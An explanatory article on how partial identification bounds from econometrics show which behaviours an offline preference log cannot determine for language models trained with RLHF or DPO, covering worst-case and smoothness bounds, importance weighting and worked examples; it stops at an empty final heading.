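# Which behaviors offline feedback data cannot pin down: what partial identification bounds show

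## What does logged feedback record, and what would it mean to pin a behavior down?

A language model takes a prompt, such as a user's question, and produces a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then adjust it to make its responses more useful and less harmful. Much of this adjustment uses feedback, in which people or other models score responses or pick the better of two. Training then makes the favored kind of response more likely.

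Developers often train a model on a fixed log of prompts, responses and judgments collected before training starts. Researchers call this offline, or logged, feedback. A log is easy to reuse and inspect, but the trained model can produce responses that the judges never saw. Partial identification, a method from econometrics, helps work out how much that matters. It gives the full range of answers consistent with both the data and a stated list of assumptions, rather than a single best estimate. Applied to a feedback log, it separates the behaviors that the feedback determines from those it would leave undetermined however large the log grew.

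### Where the responses in a log come from

In the theory of this kind of training, a language model is a *policy*, a rule π that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. The probability of response y to prompt x is written π(y|x). A response is a long series of token choices, but *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a single action, as does much of the literature. This simplification loses little, because only the text so far changes from one token to the next.

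Two policies matter besides the one in training. The *logging policy* produced the responses in the log. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the starting model that preference training should stay close to, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. (That earlier step is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.)

In the textbook set-up, the logging policy and the reference policy are the same model. The method Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization* starts by sampling two responses per prompt from the reference policy and having people compare them. They also note that developers would rather reuse public datasets, and they suggest building a substitute reference policy from the preferred responses when the model that generated a dataset is unavailable. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) allows responses from any source, including an existing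 dataset.

Developers of recent open models have used both arrangements. For LLM-jp-4, a pair of Japanese and English models, they sampled four responses per prompt from the model's own SFT version, had a judge model score each from 1 to 10, and paired the best with the worst, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). *EngGPT2* (2026) reports using pairs from two outside models, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The reference policy wrote none of the responses in that log, so an answer it gives often could be missing.

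Models also differ in how much such a log shapes their behavior. LLM-jp-4 had no reinforcement learning after its preference training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model whose developers added a round of reinforcement learning after preference training, so an analysis of the preference log covers only part of what shaped the model.

### Ratings and preference pairs

The judgments come in two main forms. A rating attaches a number to one response. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study logs of this sort from systems such as recommenders and voice assistants. Each record holds a context, the action the system took, the reward it received, and the probability that the logging policy gave to that action. *Reward* here means a number for how good a response is, written r(x, y). From it follows the *value* of a policy, the average reward that users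 would get if the policy answered them:

V(π) = average of r(x, y), over prompts x and over responses y drawn from π(·|x)

A preference pair holds less. It consists of a prompt and two responses, together with a note of which one the judge preferred. To get from such choices to rewards one needs a model of how judges choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

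σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Two equally good responses each win half the time, and as the gap widens the better one wins more often, though its probability of winning never reaches 1.

A small example will serve from here on. A user asks a model how much of a medicine to take. Suppose there are just three possible responses:

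| Response | Content | Probability under the reference policy | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An accurate answer | 0.6 | Yes |
| B | A vague answer | 0.399 | Yes |
| H | A confident and dangerous answer | 0.001 | No |

The log contains only comparisons between A and B, and nobody has compared H with anything. A wins 73% of the comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1 between A and B under the Bradley-Terry model.

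### From preferences to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the log in two steps. In step one the developers fit a *reward model*, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score. They choose it to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry model, which means minimizing

−average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

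where y_w is the winner of each logged pair and y_l the loser. In step two they adjust the policy to score well on the fitted reward without moving too far from where it began. The objective is to maximize

(average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far π has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the *density ratio* π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and it is zero when the two policies agree. A large β holds the policy near the reference, and a small one lets the reward dominate. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model from straying too far from the responses on which the reward model is accurate. This works best when the reference policy resembles the logging policy, because the penalty keeps π near the reference policy, while the reward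 model learned from logged responses.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and dividing by Z(x) makes the results sum to one. Finding Z(x) requires summing over every possible response, which takes far too much computation for a language model. This is one reason developers turned to reinforcement learning for step two.

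Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the sum. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around to express the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) equals β times the log density ratio, plus β · log Z(x). The Z(x) part is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

−average of log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

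Training raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with both measured against the reference policy. It gives more weight to pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order.

RLHF and DPO can start from the same log and in theory share the same best policy, but they treat responses outside the log differently. In the second step of RLHF, the policy in training generates new responses, and the reward model scores them whether or not any judge has seen anything similar. DPO computes its loss only on the logged responses, so many different policies can reach the same lowest loss, as Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In the medicine example, both methods have to handle H without any feedback on it.

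### Too little data, or the wrong kind

A log might fail to settle a question because it is too small, or because it is the wrong kind of log, in which case a bigger one would not help. Economists made this distinction in the 1940s. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, asked readers to suppose that the number of observations could grow without limit, and called any uncertainty that would remain a problem of *identification*. Error from a finite sample is a problem of *estimation*.

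Koopmans's first example is a market in which an economist sees only prices and quantities. Each observation is the point where a demand line crosses a supply line, and both lines shift from one period to the next. Suppose someone adds two thirds of the true demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the mixture as the demand equation. All data that fit the true equations also fit the mixture, so no statistical analysis can detect the substitution, however long the record. The economist can rule out the mixture by knowing that rainfall affects supply but not demand, because the mixture contains rainfall. A long enough record then reveals the demand line. Identification can also be partial. In another of the examples, the data determine the ratio of two coefficients but leave other parts of the same equation undetermined.

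In *A general theory of identification*, Basse and Bojinov (2020) distinguish statistical inference, which teaches "how" to learn from data, from identification analysis, which explains "what" can be learned. When the data do not single out one value, they leave an *identified set* of all the values of the unknown quantity that fit both the data and the assumptions. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls such values observationally equivalent and separates describing the set from estimating it from a sample.

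In the medicine question, the 73% could easily be off by several points if it came from a hundred comparisons of A and B. With a million comparisons, it would be close to exact, and so would the reward gap, provided the Bradley-Terry model holds. The reward of H would be as uncertain as before. From here on, pinning a behavior down means shrinking its identified set to a single value, or at least to a range narrow enough to act on.

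Sachdeva and colleagues call actions that a logging policy never takes "blind spots", and prove that they can lead a standard learning method to choose a bad policy even with infinite data. Methods for handling noisy estimates do not fix this problem, because noise does not cause it.

### Why the line blurs for language models

Koopmans's distinction is sharp when the logging policy gives some responses a probability of exactly zero. The *support* of a policy is the set of responses with positive probability, and responses outside the logging policy's support cannot enter the log. Language models rarely produce such zeros on their own. At each token, the model scores every entry in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns each score into a probability by taking its exponential and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. An exponential is never zero, so every finite string has a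 positive probability, including H and gibberish.

Training also encourages a model to give every word a little probability, which protects it against very large losses. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that a model's loss on a word approaches infinity as the probability it gave that word approaches zero.

Sampling settings can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. GPT-2 large, an older model, gives the word "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p sampling at 0.95 removes every other continuation. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* lists the same threshold for the responses in its preference log. The judge therefore could not have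 seen some strings that the model could produce without this cutoff.

Without truncation, no response is strictly off support, and a large enough log would contain them all. This is of little use in practice, because a log of n samples will probably miss any given response much rarer than one in n. If a response has probability s, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − s)^n. For a response that occurs once in n draws on average, this chance is about 63%. For one ten times rarer it is about 10%, and for one a hundred times rarer about 1%. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, describe responses this rare as "effectively invisible under finite sampling".

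So the useful notion is *effective support*, the set of responses that appear in a finite log often enough for us to learn something about them. An *uncovered response* is one outside this set. The boundary is a matter of degree and depends on the size of the log and how much evidence one wants. In practice, an uncovered response presents the problem Koopmans described, because more data of the same kind would help in principle, but nobody will ever collect enough. The analysis can then treat the log as having no information about that response.

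The number of responses per prompt, n, can be tiny. A log may hold a million prompts but only four responses to each, as with LLM-jp-4, and any conclusion about a fifth response then depends on assumptions about how feedback carries over between similar texts. Also, almost any long response is rarer than one in n when counted as an exact string, so by that count nearly everything a model can write is uncovered. Wu and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they measure which questions a model can solve, and they add up the probability of all correct answers to a question. A, B and H are likewise best read as kinds of answer with many possible wordings. Treating all the wordings of A as equally good is a further assumption, which a real log might not support.

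The same experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that behaviors too rare to show up in a log can still matter. On a set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, a base model solved 12% in one attempt, but solved all of them at least once when it had 2,048 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the trained model solved 96% in one attempt, so a low probability before training does not guarantee a low probability afterwards. The training used a program to check for correct answers, so the result does not show that preference training would have the same effect on harmful ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also warns that deployment can involve many orders of magnitude more queries than an evaluation set, so behaviors that never occurred in testing may still reach users.

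### Three unknowns about an uncovered response

Discussions of what a log leaves undetermined tend to conflate three quantities. For the medicine question, these are the reward of H, the value of a policy that sometimes answers H, and the probability that the trained policy answers H.

The reward of H depends on the response and the people it affects, so a pharmacist could determine it in a minute without looking at the log or any model. But we can know that H is dangerous without knowing how often a model will produce it, and a developer who is certain of the danger may still have trained on a log that contains no evidence of it.

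The value of a policy is the average reward of its responses, weighted by their probabilities. If a policy almost never answers H, its value may be known quite closely even when the reward of H is unknown, as long as that reward is bounded. If it answers H often, uncertainty about the reward of H makes the value uncertain too. Because value is an average, a policy can have a high value and still, on rare occasions, give a terrible answer.

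The probability of H under the trained policy depends on the loss, the reference policy, the network, and when the developers stopped training. Once the model exists, anyone with access can estimate this probability without ratings by sampling responses and counting how often H appears, although a rare response requires many samples. Before training, the question is how far the log and the training objective restrict it. The answer can differ between RLHF and DPO even on identical data, because RLHF scores new responses during training and DPO does not.

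## How does a partial identification bound work?

The simplest gap in a feedback log is a missing rating. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users were satisfied with a chatbot's answers, but only a few users left a rating. The share of satisfied users among the rest is unknown, but it must be between 0% and 100%, and that alone limits what the overall share can be.

Molinari traces economists' use of bounds like this to Corrado Gini (1921), Ragnar Frisch (1934) and Olav Reiersøl (1941), who studied the slope of a line relating two variables measured with error. Random error in x makes the fitted line too flat, while fitting x on y instead makes it too steep, so the true slope lies between the two estimates.

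The modern method grew out of a question about homelessness. Researchers had interviewed homeless people and wanted to know how many had a home six months later, but by then they could find only some of them. Researchers traditionally assumed enough about the missing people to arrive at a single answer. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1989) showed that a limit on the range of the outcome is enough for a useful bound. Manski extended the idea to treatment effects in 1990 and developed it into a general theory in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003).

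### The worst-case bound

Let Y be the outcome, and let Z be 1 if we observe it and 0 if we do not. The overall mean splits into an observed part and an unobserved part:

E[Y] = E[Y | Z = 1] · P(Z = 1) + E[Y | Z = 0] · P(Z = 0)

With enough data we can learn everything on the right-hand side except E[Y | Z = 0], the mean of the outcomes we did not see. But if every outcome lies between a lowest value L and a highest value U, this mean does too. Substituting L and then U gives the *worst-case bound*:

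E[Y | Z = 1] · P(Z = 1) + L · P(Z = 0) ≤ E[Y] ≤ E[Y | Z = 1] · P(Z = 1) + U · P(Z = 0)

Its width is (U − L) · P(Z = 0), the range of the outcome times the share of outcomes that are missing.

Suppose users rate 5% of chats, and 90% of those ratings are positive. If users were dissatisfied with all the unrated chats, they would be satisfied with 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of chats overall. If they were satisfied with all the unrated chats, the overall share would be 4.5% + 95% = 99.5%.

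The bound does not depend on the number of chats, so ten million chats with a 5% response rate give the same bound as ten thousand. To narrow it, the developer needs either a higher response rate or an assumption about the silent users. For example, if silent users are no happier than those who rate, at most 90% of them are satisfied, so the upper end falls from 99.5% to 90% while the lower end stays at 4.5%. If silent users are exactly as happy as raters, both ends are 90%. Statisticians call this stronger assumption *missing at random*, and anyone who averages the available ratings to estimate overall satisfaction relies on it.

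The method also requires L and U to be finite. If rewards could be arbitrarily low, even a tiny share of missing rewards would push the lower bound on the mean to minus infinity. By contrast, Molinari shows that the median has informative bounds whenever we observe more than half of the outcomes, even if the outcomes have no limits.

### Sharp bounds and outer bounds

In the chat example, the identified set is every share from 4.5% to 99.5%. A bound is *sharp* if it contains only values that could be true given the data and the assumptions. This one is sharp because the log would look the same whether all, some or none of the silent users were satisfied, and these possibilities cover every share in the range. No analysis of the same log could exclude any of these shares without a further assumption.

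An *outer bound* also contains the truth, but it may include values that the data rule out. It is easy to produce one by accident. In one of Molinari's examples, we observe two thirds of all outcomes, and these are spread evenly between 0 and 3. For any threshold t, the worst-case formula bounds the share of outcomes at or below t. Each of these bounds is sharp for its own threshold, but the set of distributions that satisfy all of them is only an outer bound. It includes a distribution that puts one ninth of all outcomes between 1 and 2, even though the observed outcomes in that range already make up two ninths of the total.

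An outer bound is still valid and is often much easier to compute. It may be enough, for instance, if the question is only whether a change does harm and the whole outer bound lies above zero.

### Adding sampling error

The developer has to estimate the two ends of the bound from a finite log, so the estimates contain sampling error. A confidence interval accounts for this error by moving each end outward by some number of standard errors. *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) points out that the right number depends on whether the interval should cover the whole identified set or only the true value. For 95% coverage, the interval generally has to be wider to cover the whole set.

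The true value cannot be close to both ends of a wide set. If it is near the upper end, an error in estimating the lower end hardly matters. The full 5% risk of error can then go to one side, and the multiplier on the standard error falls from the usual 1.96 to 1.645.

With 10,000 chats, the standard errors in our example are about 0.21 percentage points at the lower end and 0.07 at the upper end. The 95% interval for the true share runs from 4.2% to 99.6%. Sampling error adds less than half a point to a bound that is already 95 points wide. A log a hundred times larger would remove most of the sampling error, but the bound would still be 95 points wide.

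When the identified set is very narrow, errors at both ends matter again and 1.645 is too small. Imbens and Manski therefore choose the multiplier C to satisfy

Φ(C + √N · Δ/σ) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, N the sample size, Δ the estimated width of the set, and σ the larger of the standard deviations for the two ends. C is 1.96 when Δ is zero and approaches 1.645 as Δ grows. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses such intervals to evaluate rules for assigning reviewers to papers, with both worst-case bounds and tighter ones that assume outcomes vary smoothly.

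### Assumptions and credibility

Stronger assumptions give narrower bounds, but they are more likely to be wrong, which makes the conclusions less believable. Manski's 2003 book calls this trade-off the *law of decreasing credibility*. The law does not determine which assumptions to make. In practice, researchers start with the bound from the data alone, then add assumptions one at a time and report how much each narrows it.

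Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, did this for a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The standard margin of error was about 2.5 points, but the formula behind it treats nonresponse as random. Dominitz and Manski computed a "total margin of error" instead, which combines sampling error with the largest bias that the assumptions allow. (It is the square root of the largest possible mean squared error.)

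| Assumption about voters who did not respond | Estimate for Trump | Total margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| They have the same preferences as respondents | 54.4% | 1.3 points |
| Their support for Trump is 0 to 10 points lower | 49.5% | 5.1 points |
| Between 30% and 70% of them prefer Trump | 50.1% | 19.7 points |
| None | 50.1% | 49.3 points |

Even the fairly mild assumption in the second row erases Trump's lead. Pollsters often try to correct for nonresponse by weighting groups of respondents to match the population. This works if respondents and nonrespondents in each group have the same preferences. Dominitz and Manski show that weighting does not reduce the possible bias at all if nothing is known about the nonrespondents.

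Data can sometimes refute an assumption about the population as a whole, but not one about the missing outcomes, a distinction made in Manski's book. In the chat log, 0.5% of all chats already have a negative rating, which refutes the assumption that 99.8% of users are satisfied. But no log of this kind can refute the assumption that silent users are just like raters, because the evidence against it would be in the missing ratings.

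A more realistic assumption might be that users are equally satisfied on weekdays and at weekends. If so, the true share must lie within the worst-case bounds for both groups of chats, so the assumption is false if the two bounds do not overlap. The bounds can fail to overlap only if the two response rates add up to more than 100%, because the lower end of a group's bound cannot exceed its response rate and the upper end cannot fall below its share of missing ratings. When users rate 5% of chats in each group, the assumption will pass this test even if it is false.

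Researchers may also be tempted to choose assumptions because they lead to a single answer. Koopmans and Reiersøl warned against this in 1950, in a passage that Molinari quotes.

### Using a language model to narrow the bound

Users often decide whether to rate a chat based on how satisfied they are, so the ratings are *missing not at random*. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) studies how much a language model that reads the unrated chats can narrow the bounds.

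They begin with ratings alone. Let α(y) be the share of all chats for which the user left a rating of y. Let w(y) be the number of silent users for every user who left a rating, among those whose true rating is y. If half of these users leave a rating, w(y) is 1, and if one in twenty does, it is 19. The average true rating is then

sum over y of y · α(y) · (1 + w(y)),

where no w(y) can be negative and the shares α(y) · (1 + w(y)) must add up to 1. Everything here is linear in w, so a pair of linear programs can find the smallest and the largest average that meet these conditions. With no further information, the answer is exactly the worst-case bound.

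Next, a language model reads every transcript, rated or not, and labels it, for example as "resolved" or "unresolved". The label f is a *weak shadow variable* if, among users with the same true rating and the same known characteristics, it is unrelated to whether they left a rating. Each possible label then adds one equation to the linear programs:

sum over y of α(f, y) · w(y) = β(f)

Here α(f, y) is the share of chats with label f and an observed rating of y, and β(f) is the share with label f and no rating. The silent users implied by w must account for the labels on the unrated chats.

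Suppose that, in the chatbot example, the model labels 80% of the positively rated chats as resolved, 30% of the negatively rated ones, and 60% of the unrated ones. If s is the share of silent users who are satisfied, then 0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.6, so s is 60%. The overall share of satisfied users is 4.5% + 0.95 × 60% = 61.5%. The bound has shrunk from 95 points wide to a single value, even though the labels are often wrong.

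The result depends on the 80% and 30% rates also holding for silent users. If satisfied users who stay silent tend to have short chats, and the model labels only 70% of these as resolved, the same data would imply that about 76% of users are satisfied. Like other assumptions about missing outcomes, this one cannot be tested on the observed data. Chen and colleagues therefore add a sensitivity analysis, which lets the odds of responding vary with the label by a chosen factor and shows how the bounds widen as that factor grows.

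With a five-point scale, a two-valued label usually gives too few equations for a single answer, but the bounds can still be narrow. Chen and colleagues tested this on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Because every dialogue had a rating, they simulated missing ratings by asking language models to play customers with various personalities and estimate how likely each one was to leave a rating. They also had models assess each dialogue. On average, the bounds on the mean rating were 2.05 points wide without these assessments and 0.23 points wide with them. The midpoint of the narrower bounds was off by 0.06 points on average.

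The assessments did not have to be very accurate. Their correlation with the human ratings averaged only 0.29 to 0.39, depending on the prompt. Prompts that asked for a neutral auditor's view gave slightly narrower bounds than prompts that asked the model to imitate the customer, and yes-or-no questions gave the narrowest.

These results are encouraging, but a real chat log would be harder. A width of 2.05 on a scale that spans 4 points means that about half the ratings were missing, not 95%. The simulated customers also nearly satisfied the key assumption, and real customers might not. Among simulated dialogues with the same human rating, the probability of responding varied by less than 4.5 percentage points with the model's assessment. Sampling error is also harder to handle. In a separate simulation, an upper confidence bound from the ordinary bootstrap, a standard resampling method,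 was valid only 82% of the time instead of the intended 90%. Recomputing the estimate on much smaller subsamples brought this close to 90%.

The method also needs some human ratings to show how the labels relate to satisfaction. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) examines the case without any. If the models' errors can depend on one another in any way, the share of true positives could be anything from 0% to 100%, however many models or prompts one uses. Assuming the models tend to give higher scores to true positives does not narrow this range, but outside information about the models' accuracy does.

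### Are the bounds too wide to use?

A bound of 4.5% to 99.5% is little help to a developer deciding whether to release a chatbot. *Sensitivity to missing data assumptions* (Kline and Santos, 2013) notes that worst-case bounds have never been very popular, and that in most applied problems they allow for patterns of missing data most researchers would find implausible. Here, one end of the bound assumes that all the silent users were dissatisfied, which hardly anyone believes.

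A researcher can avoid a wide bound by asking an easier question, such as how satisfied the raters were. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, criticizes economists for doing much the same thing when they estimate a policy's effect on whichever group allows a precise answer, rather than on the people the policy is for.

Defenders of wide bounds reply that the width shows how much of a conclusion comes from assumption. In the claim that 90% of users are satisfied, for example, positive ratings account for 4.5 of the 90 points. The other 85.5 come from assuming that silent users resemble raters, which a reader can't tell from the 90% alone. People who disagree about the silent users can also all accept the worst-case bound.

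This is a good reason to report the bound, but it does not make the bound more useful for a decision. Choosing between options whose payoffs are only partly known also requires a decision rule. Kline and Santos suggest reporting results for a range of assumptions between missing at random and the worst case. Suppose a fraction k of the silent users could be entirely unlike the raters, while the rest resemble them. With k at 10%, between 81% and 91% of all users are satisfied. The claim that most users are satisfied would fail only if k reached about 47% and every one of those users were dissatisfied. Readers can then judge whether that is plausible.

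Kline and Santos applied this approach to US census data in which about a quarter of the weekly earnings were missing. The well-known rise in the financial return to schooling between 1980 and 1990 held up fairly well except among the lowest earners, but conclusions about changes between 1990 and 2000 were very sensitive to the missing data. They also used tax records for some participants in a 1973 survey to see what those who gave no valid answer had earned. Even within a demographic group, people with very high or very low earnings were the most likely to be missing, so the usual assumption that earnings are missing at random was wrong.

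## How good could a policy be if it gives responses nobody rated?

Before releasing a newly trained model, a developer would like to know how users would rate its responses. Estimating this from ratings of another policy's responses is called *off-policy evaluation*. The worst-case bound for missing ratings still applies, but in the chatbot example users determined how many ratings were missing, while here the number depends on how often the new policy gives responses nobody rated. The same log can therefore determine one policy's value almost exactly and another's hardly at all.

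### The bound on a policy's value

Let q be the probability that the policy gives an uncovered response, averaged over prompts. Let m be the average reward of its covered responses, and u the average reward of its uncovered ones. Then

V(π) = (1 − q) · m + q · u

A large enough log determines m but not u. Replacing u with the lowest and highest possible ratings, r_min and r_max, gives the worst-case bound:

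(1 − q) · m + q · r_min ≤ V(π) ≤ (1 − q) · m + q · r_max

The bounds on a policy's value have width q · (r_max − r_min), where q is the probability the policy places on uncovered responses and r_max − r_min is the range of ratings. Suppose 90% of a policy's responses are covered and average 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The covered responses contribute 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the value, and the other 10% add between 0 and 0.1. The value therefore lies in [0.72, 0.82], and collecting more ratings of the covered responses would not narrow this range.

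The developer can estimate q by sampling from the new policy. In the medicine example, the reference policy gives the dangerous answer H with probability 0.001, so the bounds on its value for that prompt are 0.001 apart. If training raised the probability of H to 0.2, the bounds would be 0.2 apart.

One policy can be provably better than another even when their bounds overlap. Suppose both give the same uncovered response 10% of the time, and their covered responses earn average rewards of 0.8 and 0.7. Their values lie in [0.72, 0.82] and [0.63, 0.73], which overlap. But the first policy is better by exactly 0.09 whatever the uncovered response's reward is, because that reward adds the same amount to both values.

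### Why importance weighting fails

The standard tool for off-policy evaluation is *importance weighting*. It multiplies each logged reward by the density ratio between the new policy π and the logging policy π₀, then averages:

estimate = average over the log of [π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] · r

A response that the new policy gives twice as often as the logging policy does counts double. When the logging policy gives every response some probability, the estimate is right on average. But a response with zero probability never enters the log, so weighting can't make up for its absence. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the resulting bias is exactly the missing responses' contribution to the new policy's value, because the method in effect gives each of them a reward of zero.

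Where the estimate falls in the range of possible values depends on where zero is on the rating scale. In the 90% example, the estimate converges to 0.72, the lowest possible value. If the developer makes the harmless change of subtracting 1 from every rating, so that the scale runs from −1 to 0, the estimate converges to 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18. That is 0.82 on the original scale, the highest possible value.

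The mistake can also change which policy looks best. On the scale from −1 to 0, suppose a policy chooses unsupported actions 60% of the time, each worth −1. If its other actions contribute −0.1, its true value is −0.7, but its estimate is −0.1. It looks as good as a fully supported policy whose true value is −0.1. An evaluator can detect the problem from the weights, because their average converges to 1 − q. An average of 0.9 instead of 1 would show that the new policy places 10% of its probability outside the log's support.

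Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities cause a similar problem. Suppose the new policy gives a response 10% of the time and the logging policy gives it once in a million. A log of 10,000 samples has about a 99% chance of not containing the response, in which case the estimate omits its contribution. If the response does appear once, its weight is 100,000, and it adds ten times its own reward to an estimate that should never exceed 1.

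Long responses make this worse, since the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the ratios at each step are independent and identically distributed, the mean square of the product grows exponentially with length. If the mean square is 1.05 per token, it is about 17,000 for a 200-token response.

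### Narrowing the bound with smoothness

The worst-case bound allows an uncovered response to have any reward at all, even if it differs by one harmless word from a response with a thousand good ratings. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy Evaluation Beyond Overlap*, rule this out by assuming that similar cases have similar average outcomes. The formal version is a *Lipschitz condition*:

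|r(y) − r(y′)| ≤ L · d(y, y′)

Here d is a distance, and L limits how fast the average reward can change with d. Khan and colleagues measure distances between users or other contexts, separately for each action, and leave distances between actions to future work. For a language model, we would want distances between responses or between prompt-response pairs. The derivation is the same for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

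Each covered response now limits its neighbors. If it has reward r(y′), an uncovered response y cannot have a reward below r(y′) − L · d(y, y′) or above r(y′) + L · d(y, y′). Taking the tightest of these limits gives a lower and an upper *envelope*:

lower(y) = the largest r(y′) − L · d(y, y′) over covered y′, or r_min if that is higher

upper(y) = the smallest r(y′) + L · d(y, y′) over covered y′, or r_max if that is lower

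The policy's value is lowest if every uncovered response's reward is at its lower envelope, and highest if every one is at its upper envelope. In the 90% example, suppose L is 1 and every uncovered response is at distance 0.2 from a covered one rated 0.8. The uncovered rewards then lie between 0.6 and 1, so they contribute between 0.06 and 0.1 to the value. This narrows the interval from [0.72, 0.82] to [0.78, 0.82]. The upper end doesn't change because 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, the top of the scale. If each uncovered response also had a covered neighbor rated 0.3 at distance 0.4, its reward could be at most 0.7, and the upper end would fall to 0.79.

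Constraints between uncovered responses never tighten the bound, because the triangle inequality makes a detour through an uncovered response at least as long as the direct route from a covered one. Computing the envelopes therefore takes about n² operations for n data points, compared with as many as n⁵ for the large linear program that would include those constraints. The bounds are also sharp, because the lower and upper envelopes each satisfy the Lipschitz condition and agree with all the covered rewards, so either could be the true reward function.

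Khan and colleagues tested the method on the Yeast data set, a classification problem with eight features, where they could check the answer. They turned it into a log in which a policy guesses one of four classes and earns 1 for a correct guess. The logging policy never guessed a class that its model gave less than a 5% chance. With samples of 3,000 or more, the fitted rewards always changed too quickly to be consistent with L = 1. With L = 3 and 10,000 samples, the bounds contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 96.9% of trials, compared with 99.2% for worst-case bounds.

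They also used 16,628 visits to the Yahoo front page in 2009, when the site chose featured articles at random. By discarding some visits, they simulated a logging policy that showed users with a low score on one feature only the more promising articles. They then evaluated policies that applied this restriction to fewer users, which left 4.3% to 16.8% of the data points without support. A fitted model's predictions overestimated the click rates. With L = 1, the smooth bounds were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds, and they narrowed most where the fewest points lacked support.

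These results depend heavily on the choice of L. L must be at least as large as the steepest change among the cases the log covers, but Khan and colleagues warn that rewards may change faster outside them. They suggest starting instead from the decision and considering which values of L would support it. For example, one of the Yahoo policies has a click rate of at least 4.5% as long as L is no more than 0.5, and people who know the site can discuss whether that limit is plausible.

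### Can a distance between texts support this?

For text, the first difficulty is measuring the distance between responses. Changing a single word can turn a safe dose into a lethal one, yet common measures of similarity may barely change. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grants that are identical except that one has "may" where the other has "may very well". Their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them, have a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the sentences raises it to 0.98.

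If the embeddings have length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a straight-line distance of 0.2, the same as in the worked example. With L = 1, if a sentence is rated 0.8, its negation must be rated at least 0.6. If the negation is dangerous and should be rated 0, L must be at least 4. But with L = 4, a covered neighbor at distance 0.2 no longer guarantees a rating above 0, and the interval for the policy's value returns to [0.72, 0.82].

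Word overlap has the same problem. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) finds that when people reverse a statement by making a small edit, the two versions share on average about 72% of their combined vocabulary, while faithful restatements in different words share about 6%. The comparison is partly unfair to embeddings, because people tend to write reversals as small edits. When word overlap was held constant, embeddings no longer placed reversals closer than restatements, and sometimes placed them farther away. This suggests that a good embedding represents some of the meaning. But a Lipschitz bound can fail even when the embedding works well on average, because one pair of nearby responses with very different values is enough to violate it.

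A distance trained to put safe and dangerous answers far apart would work for H only if the training captured that H is dangerous, which is the missing information. Such a distance amounts to a reward model. High dimensions also make the bound harder to estimate. In the worst case, the mean squared error of the estimated bound shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d+2)), where d is now the number of dimensions. For an embedding with 1,000 dimensions, a million times more data would reduce this error by less than 3%.

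Smoothness is more believable within a narrow class of edits, such as spelling corrections. Khan and colleagues also mention *monotonicity*, the assumption that the outcome only moves one way as some feature increases. For example, a developer might assume that adding a factual error to an answer never improves it. The reward of each rated answer would then be an upper bound on the reward of the same answer with errors added, and the developer wouldn't need to define a distance between answers.

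### Learning from a log with gaps

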